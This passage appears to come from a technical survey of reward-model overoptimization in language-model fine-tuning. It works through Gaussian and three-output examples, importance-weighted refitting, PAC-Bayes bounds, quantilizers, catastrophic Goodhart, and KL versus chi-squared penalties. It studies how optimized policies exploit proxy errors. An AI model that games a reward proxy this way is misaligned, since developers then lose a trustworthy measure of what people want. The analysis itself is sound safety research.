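On base outputs, the proxy looks like a decent predictor of the true reward, with a correlation of 0.47. As β falls, the true reward at first rises with the proxy and peaks at about 0.31 near β = 1.5. By β = 0.5, it has dropped to a third of its starting value.

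A, B and C stay the same as the policy changes. Under π0, two outputs that differ are most often A and B, which the proxy ranks correctly, but at β = 0.5 they are most often B and C, which it ranks in the wrong order. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives a smaller example with two points. That 2026 paper splits the reward into a true and a spurious part, and shows that fine-tuning can lower the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

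### "But the proxy never changed"

A defender of the Bayesian reading can object that the formula still holds because a frozen reward model is a fixed function. The optimal policy is still exactly the posterior, whether β is 0.5 or 3. The three scores in the table above stayed at 0, 1 and 3 throughout, so if the scores are the data, the data did not change.

This is right about the identity, but the identity relates the policy only to r̂ and π0, not to the true reward r. Developers need a separate reason to believe that r̂ stands in for r. They rely on having fitted and checked r̂ on averages under π0, but those averages provide little information about outputs that the base policy rarely produces. The optimized policy concentrates where r̂ is high, and the tilt favors these outputs in the same way whether r̂ is high because of r or because of e.

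Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways to fail: choosing a target distribution that does not capture what people want, and approximating the target badly. The identity guarantees that a perfect optimizer approximates the target well, but proxy error makes the target itself wrong.

Ordinary posteriors have a similar problem, because they concentrate on parameter values with a low loss on the sample, and some of those losses are low by chance. But every observation counts toward the loss of every θ, so for a given θ the error in the average loss shrinks roughly as 1/√n. A preference comparison between two ordinary summaries is direct evidence about only those two, and it bears on a strange summary only as far as the reward model generalizes correctly. In the Gaussian example, half of the outputs at β = 0.5 have a proxy reward above 4, compared with about two in every 1,000 base outputs,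 so a developer with 1,000 labeled base outputs would have about two with which to check the proxy in that range.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much errors among the highest-scoring outputs matter when true rewards under the base policy are uniform between 0 and 1. The proxy has the same distribution and is a function of the true reward, so it can err only by misordering outputs. The KL divergence then depends on β alone, and an output with proxy score u enters the average true reward with weight exp(u/β). An output with a score of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as one with a score of 0 when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as much when β = 0.1.

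They computed the chance that the optimized policy beats the base policy for several faulty proxies. A proxy that reversed the order of the best outputs did acceptably at small KL, but its win rate collapsed as the KL grew. A proxy that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close to the optimum at moderate KL, even though it misgraded the rest. *CARE* (2026) extends the argument to a reward that developers update during training, where the main source of error is the high-scoring region the policy is moving toward.

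A larger β keeps the policy away from such regions, but it does not change e(x) for any output x. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without correcting the proxy.

### Fitting a proxy for the policy it will produce

Developers who know they will optimize a reward model could fit it with that in mind. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this in a simplified setting called a Gaussian single-index model. Each input x stands for a prompt and reply, and under π0 it is a list of d independent standard normal numbers. The true reward is a polynomial function of x's position along one hidden direction, and it has an upper limit. Each label y is the true reward plus bounded noise.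 The reward model is a two-layer neural network.

What matters for the policy is prediction error on the outputs it will favor. The ideal policy's probabilities are proportional to π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β), so its average squared error is proportional to

E_π0[exp(r(x)/β)·(y − r̂(x))²]

This is an ordinary prediction problem on base-policy data with exponential weights, which are Shimodaira's weights for the ideal policy. At β = 1, an input with a true reward of 3 counts about 20 times as much as one with a true reward of 0, and at β = 0.5 about 400 times as much. The true reward r is unknown, so Higuchi and colleagues replace it with either the noisy label y or the score of an earlier, frozen reward model. Using an earlier model is closer to practice but gives weaker guarantees, because that model's errors affect how the samples are weighted.

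Their network learns in two stages, each with its own temperature, the number that divides the reward in the exponent. In the first stage, the network finds the hidden direction. They prove that this works at any fixed temperature above a threshold that does not grow with d. A much lower temperature could make the network learn mostly from a few misleading high-reward samples before it finds the direction, while a very high one makes the weights nearly equal and loses the benefit of weighting. In the second stage, the network fits the shape of the reward. The temperature in this stage is the β of the deployed policy, and it can be lower than in the first.

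Lowering β can bring the policy closer to a target that strongly favors high rewards, but it also magnifies errors in the fitted reward. Higuchi and colleagues call a value of β admissible if their bound on the true reward lost to learning errors stays within a chosen tolerance. They give no universal numerical range because the admissible values depend on the network's size, how precisely it found the direction, the number of samples, and how well the weighted data cover the policies between the ideal one and the learned one. If the target β is not admissible, they recommend the admissible value with the best remaining trade-off.

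In their formulas, if the reward has an ordinary rounded peak and the weights come from the labels, the part of the bound due to limited data is proportional to β^(−1.375) divided by the fourth root of the sample size. Halving β then requires about 45 times as many samples to keep this part the same size, even if coverage gets no worse. Since this is an upper bound, the true requirement may be lower. Weights from an earlier reward model shrink the admissible set further.

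The setting is far from a language model. The inputs are Gaussian, only one direction matters, and the analysis assumes perfect policy optimization and cuts off extreme inputs. But optimization makes the proxy's errors more harmful even though the network can approximate the true reward arbitrarily closely, given enough neurons and a well-learned direction.

### Measurements of the proxy's accuracy

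In a toy task, Ackermann and colleagues measured a reward model's accuracy as they optimized a policy against it. The policy chose points in a square, starting from a normal distribution around the center. The true reward was a bumpy surface, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units. The researchers drew pairs of points from the current policy and counted how often the reward model ranked them in the same order as the true reward. Its accuracy was good at first but dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. Refitting the reward model with importance weights after 200,000 samples, without new labels, made it more accurate near the current policy. Three rounds of training brought the policy close to the best possible one.

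For language models, they reported win rates against reference answers, judged by a larger reward model instead of people. In one set of single runs on summarization, the standard method won 59.6% of comparisons. Measuring the penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, with the reward model unchanged, raised this to 67.5%, and refitting the reward model as well raised it to 71.7%. Most of the gain came without correcting the proxy, which suggests that the old reward model was still useful at some distance from the base policy. The correction was also very small, because they raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. These win rates therefore make it hard to infer how much accuracy the reward model had lost.

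Ranking accuracy can also fail to reveal the problem at all. In the Gaussian example, the mean error goes from 0 to 2, but the proxy ranks 75% of pairs correctly at every β because the tilt shifts the true reward and the error without changing their spread or making them dependent. To notice the error, a developer would have to compare the proxy's scores with true rewards on a common scale.

A reward model can lose a lot of accuracy when its inputs shift, even if no policy caused the shift. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, trained a reward model on short fragments of arguments and tested it on long student essays. Its scores had a correlation of 0.516 with the essays' ratings, compared with 0.857 for a reward model trained on essays. The students weren't writing to get high scores from that reward model, but an optimized policy favors the outputs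 that its proxy overrates, so a shift of similar size caused by a policy could do more harm.

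## What can data from the base policy reveal about the proxy's errors under a new policy?

Developers often have thousands of human judgments of the base policy's outputs and few or none of the new policy's. Collecting new judgments is the direct way to measure the proxy's error, but it takes time and money. Off-policy evaluation is cheaper because it estimates how one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. The developer reuses the old judgments, weighting each one by how much more or less often the new policy would produce that output than the base policy would.

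### Reweighting old labels

Suppose a developer has n outputs from π0, and each output x_i has a label y_i that measures its true reward without bias. The importance weight of an output is w(x) = π(x)/π0(x). The reweighted estimate of the proxy's mean error under the new policy π is

(1/n)·Σ w(x_i)·(r̂(x_i) − y_i)

Like Shimodaira's weighted loss, this is right on average.

In the three-output example, output C makes up 5% of base outputs and 89% of the policy's outputs at β = 0.5, so each labeled C gets a weight of 17.8. About 500 of 10,000 labeled base outputs are C. Their labels show that C's proxy reward is 3 too high, and the reweighted average error is close to the policy's actual mean error of 2.66.

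The estimate requires overlap, meaning that π0 gives some probability to every output that π can produce. It also requires that people would still judge each output as they did when the developer collected the labels. In the earlier example of raters who become suspicious of citations, the estimate from the reweighted labels would still be 70% approval when the real rate had fallen to 40%. No choice of weights can fix this, because the old data contain no judgments by suspicious raters.

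The developer should also use labels that the reward model was not trained on. A reward model partly memorizes the noise in its training labels, so its errors on them look too small. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares policy optimization to selective inference, in which analysts choose a hypothesis and test it on the same data.

The weights are easy to compute for a language model because both policies assign an exact probability to any text. But as Ackermann and colleagues point out, the developer needs to know which policy generated each labeled output and the probability that policy assigned to it.

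### What 10,000 labels are worth

Even when both conditions hold, uneven weights cost precision. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

n / (1 + χ²)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of w² under π0 minus one. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) motivates the formula with an error bound. If a quantity never exceeds M in size, and the weights are rescaled to sum to one, the mean squared error of its reweighted average is at most 4M²·(1 + χ²)/n.

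In the Gaussian example, the weight of an output is w = exp(r̂/β − 1/β²). Under π0, r̂ is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so the average of w² is exp(2/β²).

| Policy | KL, in nats | 1 + χ² | Worth of 10,000 labels | Worth of 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| β = 2 | 0.25 | 1.65 | 6,065 | 3,679 |
| β = 1 | 1 | 7.39 | 1,353 | 183 |
| β = 0.5 | 4 | 2,981 | 3.4 | 0.001 |

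At β = 0.5, a developer would need about three million labeled base outputs to learn as much as they would from 1,000 labeled outputs of the new policy.

The last column is worse because reward models usually learn from comparisons between two replies. The policy generates both replies, so the weight of a pair is the product of their two weights, and the factor 1 + χ² is squared. At β = 0.5, the squared factor is about nine million.

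These losses also occur with distributions other than the normal. For any two policies, 1 + χ² is at least exp(KL), and *Importance Sampling* (2015) accordingly suggests that the required sample grows exponentially with the KL divergence. For a policy 10 nats from its base, n labels give an effective sample size of at most n/22,000. In the three-output example, by contrast, 1 + χ² is 15.8 at β = 0.5, so 10,000 labels give an effective sample size of about 630. Reweighting works there because the output that the policy favors wasn't very rare under the base policy.

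The formula is only a rule of thumb. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) trace it to work from 1992 and argue that its derivation involves too many approximations for the result to be reasonable. The formula also depends only on the weights, so it gives the same answer whatever the developer wants to estimate. This matters in the Gaussian example because the proxy error tends to be largest where the weights are largest. The large-sample variance of the estimated mean error there is exp(2/β²)·(1 + 1/β²)/n, which gives 10,000 labels an effective sample size of 677 at β = 1 and less than one at β = 0.5.

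When the weights fail badly, the estimated error tends to be too low. At β = 0.25, the Gaussian policy's outputs have a mean proxy reward of 8 and a mean error of 4. The highest proxy reward among 10,000 base outputs is typically about 5.4, and outputs with that score have an average error of 2.7. If the developer rescales the weights to sum to one, as is common, the estimate will usually be around 2.7 or lower.

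The developer can notice this without labels by reweighting the proxy reward itself and comparing the result with the mean score of a sample from the new policy. In this case the reweighted value would be about 5.4 and the sample mean about 8.

### Modeling the error instead

Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, contrast reweighting with the "direct method", which fits a model of the feedback and relies on its predictions. In the Gaussian example, outputs with proxy reward r̂ have an average error of r̂/2. A developer who fitted a straight line to the errors of 10,000 labeled base outputs would estimate the slope of 1/2 with a standard error of 0.005. At β = 0.5, the mean proxy reward is 4, so the line would predict a mean error of 2 with a standard error of 0.02, compared with about 1.2 for the reweighted estimate.

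The direct method does much better here because the error follows a straight line at every score. Base outputs can't confirm this for scores they never reach, and the line fitted to x² on [0,1] showed how inaccurate such an extrapolation can be. Old labels therefore give an estimate that relies on few assumptions near the base policy, but further away it depends increasingly on how the developer expects the errors to continue.

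### Refitting the reward model

Ackermann and colleagues use the weights to retrain the proxy as well, in a method called Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling. They argue that standard training goes wrong even with unlimited data. Let θ_base be the reward-model parameter with the lowest average loss on pairs from the base policy, and θ_now the one with the lowest average loss on pairs from the current policy. More base-policy comparisons bring the fitted parameter closer to θ_base. But the next policy update uses scores for the current policy's outputs, where θ_base has at least as high an average loss as θ_now and generally a higher one. The fitted parameter is therefore an inconsistent estimate of θ_now, and the direction in which training moves the policy is generally inconsistent too.

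Like Shimodaira's case for weighting, the argument depends on misspecification. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the reward model's family generally does not contain the true reward.

Their remedy multiplies the loss on each base-policy comparison by the pair's importance weight. Let W be the largest such weight, C the largest possible loss on one comparison, and R_n the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well reward models in the family can fit random noise in n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the refitted model's expected loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds that of θ_now by at most

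4·W·R_n + W·C·√(2·ln(2/δ)/n)

For a fixed W, this bound shrinks to zero as n grows, provided R_n does too. Without weights, the excess loss would generally level off above zero. But the bound is proportional to W, so if W doubles, the developer needs about four times as many comparisons to keep the bound the same. In the three-output example at β = 0.5, W is 315, the weight of a pair in which both replies are C. In the Gaussian example, the weights have no upper limit, so the theorem does not apply.

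Ackermann and colleagues note that overlap always holds for language models, because the softmax function that produces their probabilities never outputs exactly zero. But W can still be large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^235 possible replies of 50 tokens, so the least likely has a probability of at most about 10^−235. No realistic data set contains such a reply, so if the new policy favors one, the old comparisons provide no direct evidence about it.

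### The language-model experiments

To measure success, Ackermann and colleagues needed a true reward they could compute for any output. They followed a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled 278,496 pairs of replies from the base policy. They trained a smaller proxy on these labels, optimized a policy against the proxy, and had the gold model compare the policy's replies with reference replies.

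The gold model in this design is frozen, so the score it gives a reply doesn't change when the policy does. The design also removes the noise of human labels, since the preferred reply was always the one with the higher gold score.

The comparison method used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a single reward model throughout. (The largest policy used a related algorithm, GRPO.) The corrected method used the same algorithm but retrained the reward model with importance weights between rounds. It also measured each round's KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one.

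| Policy and task | Standard method | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% ± 2.7 | 71.4% ± 2.9 | 73.6% ± 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row gives means and standard deviations over three random seeds, and the others are single runs. The gains don't depend on this particular gold model. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeler and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 62.9% and 70.4%.

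The method clearly helps, but it is doubtful that importance weighting is the reason. The researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which makes them nearly equal. They suggest that this is roughly the same as taking the geometric mean of the per-token probability ratios. For a pair of 106-token replies, however, the geometric mean corresponds to a power of about 0.005, so the actual weights were even closer to equal. Larger powers, up to 0.03, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend.

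The single-run ablations described earlier are consistent with this. Just moving the reference point of the KL penalty raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full two-round method reached 68.6%, but the extra 1.1 points are less than the spread between seeds in the main experiment. With three rounds, the refitted reward models added 4.2 points, again on one seed.

One possible reason moving the reference helps so much is that it weakens the penalty. With an unchanged proxy and perfect optimization, the two are equivalent. One round turns π0 into a policy proportional to π0·exp(r̂/β), and a second round starting from that policy multiplies by exp(r̂/β) again, which gives the optimal policy for β/2. Ackermann and colleagues recognized this effect, so they also tried smaller values of β in ordinary PPO. This improved PPO's gold score but did not match the full method.

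If the reward model changes from r̂1 to r̂2 between rounds, the final exponent is (r̂1 + r̂2)/β, so the policy maximizes the average of the two reward models under a penalty of β/2. Other researchers have found that combining several reward models improves results, so refitting might help even with equal weights, as long as the refitted models make somewhat different mistakes. A run that refits the reward model with equal weights would separate the effect of averaging from the effect of importance weighting, but the paper doesn't report one. The better evidence for importance weighting is the two-dimensional toy task, where the researchers used the weights at full strength.

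### A posterior over policies

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") is related to the Bayesian reading of policy optimization, and it rigorously accounts for real data from the base policy. It gives performance guarantees for a distribution that a learner chooses after seeing data. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) surveys its use in bandit problems, where a learner chooses actions and receives a reward for each. The learner fixes a prior over policies, looks at logged actions and rewards, and forms a posterior. The theory bounds how far the posterior's true mean reward can be from an importance-weighted estimate.

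Sakhi and colleagues connect a posterior over parameters to a policy over outputs by describing a policy as a mixture of decision rules. Each parameter value defines a rule that always picks the action it scores highest. Drawing a parameter at random and following its rule gives a stochastic policy, and they prove that every policy can be described this way. A distribution over parameters is therefore also a policy, and the base policy serves as the prior.

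Gouverneur, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025), in *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits*, start from a simple version of the bound. Take rewards between 0 and 1, n logged actions from π0, and π0 itself as the prior. Let ε be the smallest probability that π0 gives to any action, and fix a positive number λ in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reweighted estimate for every policy π is within

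λ/(8nε²) + [KL(π‖π0) + ln(2/δ)]/λ

of the policy's true mean reward. Subtracting this margin from the estimate gives a guaranteed minimum. The policy with the highest guaranteed minimum maximizes the estimated reward minus KL(π‖π0)/λ, which is the objective J with β = 1/λ. The solution is again an exponential tilt of π0, but the exponent now contains observed rewards instead of a proxy's scores.

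The bound also implies that the penalty strength β should shrink as 1/√n, because the best λ for a given divergence grows in proportion to √n. The penalty protects against sampling error, so a weaker penalty is enough as data accumulate. The usual penalty on a language model does not depend on the amount of data in this way.

In the three-output example, the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. Suppose the developer measures them on 10,000 base outputs and sets λ = 32. The smallest base probability is 0.05. The tilted policy produces B almost every time, and with 95% confidence its mean true reward is at least about 0.68. The base policy's is 0.25, and the policy that optimized the faulty proxy at β = 0.5 had 0.08. (A policy that nearly always gives the same output has collapsed, so the guarantee doesn't replace the penalty's other job.)

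For whole replies from a language model, ε is so small that the bound is useless. Sakhi and colleagues reduce this problem by clipping, which means dividing by a threshold τ whenever the base policy's probability for an action is below τ. If rewards are never negative, clipping can only lower the estimate on average, so they can still derive a guaranteed minimum. However, actions the base policy rarely takes get little credit, even if they are excellent.

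Their rule is to deploy the new policy only if its guaranteed minimum reward exceeds the base policy's reward, and otherwise to keep collecting data with the base policy. They criticize the common practice of tuning the penalty on held-out data. Developers who do this select a policy using the same noisy estimates that made the penalty necessary, and they lose the guarantee.

A developer can't simply insert an effective sample size into an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that a weighted average needs a different inequality, because terms with large weights can vary over a wider range. For multi-step tasks, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a term for the variance of the weights, among other errors.

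Flynn and colleagues found in experiments that some bounds for logged data were surprisingly tight, while those for learning during deployment were loose. All the bounds they surveyed assume that each action's reward distribution stays fixed. They found no PAC-Bayes method for first fitting a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it, which is what language model developers usually do. Tang and colleagues have since derived a PAC-Bayes bound for this case, in which the reward model's error shifts as the policy changes.

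### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Developers often choose a reward model by how often it ranks the better response first on a fixed benchmark. This accuracy score weights every test item equally, regardless of how likely the optimized policy is to produce the responses in it.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones. Reward models' scores on it correlated strongly with their results in best-of-N sampling, in which the base policy writes N replies and the reward model picks one. For PPO, the scores helped but were not enough to identify the best reward model. Results could be much worse if the reward model and the policy descended from different language models, even if the reward model had a top score.

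Importance weights may explain the difference between best-of-N and PPO. Best-of-N makes an output at most N times as likely as it was under the base policy, while PPO has no comparable limit. If no two replies tie, 1 + χ² for best-of-N is N²/(2N − 1), which is about 8.3 for N = 16, so 10,000 labels from the base policy would still be about as informative as 1,200 from the best-of-N policy.

Several other papers have found that accuracy is a poor guide to training results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation between the two and notes that reward models with similar accuracy can produce quite different policies. For *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), researchers trained a policy against each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation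 in the policies' performance, while accuracy on their own cultural-awareness benchmark explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons. Plain accuracy predicted training results weakly, but a score that also accounted for the quality of the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one data set.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports less encouraging rank correlations with PPO results, at 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks and 0.37 for its new one. All of the paper's rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the researchers had ranked only six reward models. With six models, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be chance. The people who proposed the new measures in these last three papers also tested them, so the higher correlations need independent confirmation.

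Accuracy predicts so little partly because some errors hardly matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed training by gradient steps and found that, unless an output deserved the top score, a wrong score below the policy's initial average usually does no harm, because training moves probability away from outputs with below-average scores anyway. Some errors even help, because training can stall around mediocre outputs that are already common, and a reward model that underrates them steers the policy toward better ones.

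They also prove that errors on outputs with a low initial probability have a negligible effect. This is compatible with the Gaussian example, where rare outputs with high scores cause most of the trouble, because the two results concern different stages of optimization. The theorem covers training without a penalty for a limited time, while the Gaussian example describes the optimal policy for a given β. The theorem's threshold for a "low" probability shrinks exponentially with training time, so its guarantee weakens quickly.

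Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design versions of ranking accuracy that discount harmless mistakes. These versions usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation could still be weak.

Developers can get more specific predictions by sampling from the policy they plan to train. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) predicts how a change to a reward model will alter a policy's behavior, using the difference between the old and new scores on the policy's own samples. The exponential tilt suggests why this can work. If an edit changes the proxy reward by Δ(x), the new optimal policy is the old one multiplied by exp(Δ/β) and renormalized. For a small edit, the average of any measurable feature f, such as reply length, then changes by about Cov(f, Δ)/β. Estimating this covariance requires samples and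 scores but no human labels. Developers can use it to predict that replies will get longer, but not whether people will like them better.

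## What does a penalty toward the base policy guarantee when the world does not react?

Old labels are too few to estimate the proxy's error far from the base policy, but they may still help to bound it. A bound requires only the size of the errors under the base policy, a measure of how far the new policy has moved, and a fixed error function e, so that a given output has the same error whichever policy produces it. The bound therefore doesn't apply if raters change their standards or the environment adapts to the policy.

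### Three bounds

Suppose that no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy, for some q between 0 and 1. Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. With the importance weights w(x) from before,

E_π[c] = E_π0[w·c] ≤ (1/q)·E_π0[c]

If one in a million of the base policy's replies is harmful and q is 0.01, at most one in 10,000 of the new policy's replies is harmful. This bound holds even if nobody knows which replies are harmful. It does require that costs not be negative, because the new policy might otherwise drop the outputs whose negative costs were offsetting the positive ones.

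*Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposed a design that achieves the highest mean proxy reward possible under such a cap. A quantilizer ranks outputs by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q of the base policy's probability, and samples from the outputs it keeps in proportion to their base probabilities. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. For best-of-N sampling, the corresponding cap is N.

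In the three-output example, a quantilizer with q = 0.3 drops A and produces B 83% of the time and C 17% of the time. The mean error rises from 0.15 to 0.5, which is the limit of 0.15/0.3. The mean true reward is 0.83, whereas it never exceeded about 0.31 under a KL penalty. However high C's score is, the quantilizer makes C only 3.3 times as likely as it was under the base policy.

A KL penalty sets no such cap, so a bound based on KL needs an assumption about the errors. Call e sub-Gaussian with constant σ if, for every λ > 0,

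log E_π0[exp(λ·(e − E_π0[e]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2

This condition means that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. A normal error with standard deviation σ satisfies it with equality. Any error confined to an interval of length R satisfies it with σ = R/2.

To prove the bound, tilt the base policy by exp(λe) and call the result p_λ. The rearrangement that produced the optimal policy now gives

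KL(π‖p_λ) = KL(π‖π0) − λ·E_π[e] + log E_π0[exp(λe)]

The left side is never negative. Combining this with the sub-Gaussian condition and dividing by λ gives

E_π[e] − E_π0[e] ≤ KL(π‖π0)/λ + λσ²/2

The right side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2·KL). So the mean error can rise by at most σ√(2·KL).

The chi-squared bound needs only a finite variance. Let σ be the ordinary standard deviation of the error under π0. The weights average to one under π0, so

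E_π[e] − E_π0[e] = E_π0[(w − 1)·(e − E_π0[e])] ≤ σ√χ²

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the sizes of its two factors.

This table applies the bounds to the optimal KL-regularized policies at β = 0.5.

| | Gaussian example | Three-output example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual mean error | 2 | 2.66 |
| Limit from the density cap | none, because w has no upper limit | 2.66 |
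| Limit from KL | 2.83 | 3.41 |
| Limit from chi-squared | 54.6 | 2.66 |

In the Gaussian example, half of the policy's 4 nats go toward raising the true reward. If all 4 went toward raising the error, the error would reach exactly 2.83. The chi-squared limit is far looser because it must hold for every error function with a variance of 1, including those with the largest errors on the outputs that gained the most probability. The three-output example is close to that case, since C has all of the error and most of the gain in probability.

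The KL bound can be useful even when reweighting won't work. If σ = 1, the mean error of a policy 10 nats from its base can be at most 4.5 higher than the base's. But the σ in the KL bound is hard to estimate because it depends on how rare the largest errors are, and 10,000 labels contain almost no information about an error that occurs once in 100 million outputs.

### When a rare error is very large

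Suppose that the proxy is accurate except on one kind of output, which it overrates by 10,000 and which the base policy produces with probability 10⁻⁸. The mean error under the base policy is 0.0001 and the standard deviation is 1. Now raise the probability of that output to 0.01 and scale the others down to make room. The divergence is

0.01·log(0.01/10⁻⁸) + 0.99·log(0.99) ≈ 0.13 nats

and the mean proxy reward rises by about 100, all of it error. A developer who took the standard deviation of 1 and assumed normal errors would have calculated a limit of 0.5. The KL bound itself is still correct, because the error lies in an interval of length 10,000 and is therefore sub-Gaussian with σ = 5,000. But that only limits the rise to about 2,500.

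Chi-squared divergence registers the move. It is about 0.01²/10⁻⁸ = 10,000, so σ√χ² is 100, which matches the actual rise.

With a stronger KL penalty, the optimal policy gives this output a probability below 1% only if β is above about 720. At that strength, an ordinary output whose proxy reward is 1 higher than another's gains only 0.14% in relative probability, so the policy hardly improves.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this failure. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the base policy, then a policy can have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

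The construction picks a high threshold t and gives the outputs above it a total probability of m/t, for some constant m. This adds at least about m to the mean. The KL divergence from the base policy is roughly (m/t)·log(1/P(t)) nats, where P(t) is the base probability of exceeding t. Under a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t rises.

For example, if P(t) = t⁻³ for t above 1 and m = 10, the construction adds about 15 to the mean at any high threshold. As t increases from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the KL divergence falls from 0.02 to 0.0003 nats, while the chi-squared divergence rises from about one million to 100 million.

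Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, where each token is added to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. A policy can then produce any distribution over texts. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the base policy has almost the same true reward. The proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the true reward barely changes. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

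Limiting chi-squared divergence doesn't always work. If P(t) = t⁻¹·⁵, the error has a finite mean but infinite variance. The same construction then adds about 30 to the mean error with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.1 at t = 1,000,000 and 0.01 at t = 100,000,000. A density cap still works, because it requires only that the base policy's mean error be finite.

A policy can limit harm without improving the true reward, though. A quantilizer samples from the base policy conditional on a high proxy reward, and Kwa and colleagues analyze this kind of selection. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the mean true reward returns to its base value as the threshold rises, because nearly all of the top scores come from error.

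With light-tailed, independent errors and a true reward that has no upper limit, they prove the opposite. Weakening the KL penalty then raises the mean true reward indefinitely, as in the Gaussian example. Independence is essential here. They consider a true reward that is standard normal and an error that is always zero on average, but has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and is exactly zero otherwise. Selection for high scores then favors outputs in the noisy range, so the true reward stops improving. (They put the limit at 0. A direct calculation gives 1, but either way it is finite.)

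Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models are heavy-tailed. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for texts that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in mean reward. That is very little reward for so much divergence, unlike in the example with an error of 10,000, where the policy needed little divergence to raise its reward.

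The evidence favors light tails for those models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors. Even with a heavy tail, training may never find the low-divergence policies that the theorem describes. A developer can also remove the heavy tail by clipping the proxy reward to a fixed range, but this can introduce a new error if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as trading profits are.

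### KL or chi-squared?

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that developers should penalize chi-squared divergence because it measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Preference data reveal only differences in reward between two replies, so they consider the error in the predicted difference. If its mean square is ε² when both replies come from π0, then its mean absolute value is at most

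√((1 + χ²)·ε²)

when one of the replies comes from π instead. This follows from Cauchy–Schwarz again. No comparable bound holds with KL in place of chi-squared unless the errors have light tails.

The two penalties also produce different optimal policies. Suppose a developer maximizes E_π[r̂] − (β/2)·χ²(π‖π0), which is how Huang and colleagues scale the penalty. The best policy then has weights

w(x) = max(0, 1 + (r̂(x) − k)/β)

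with k chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. The weight grows linearly with the proxy reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. If proxy rewards lie in a range of length R, no weight exceeds 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) for KL. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. A chi-squared penalty on a bounded proxy therefore creates a density cap, and Taylor's bound applies to the result.

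Here are policies of all three kinds for the three-output example, with settings that give them similar mean proxy rewards.

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean proxy | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.29 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 1.48 | 0.55 |
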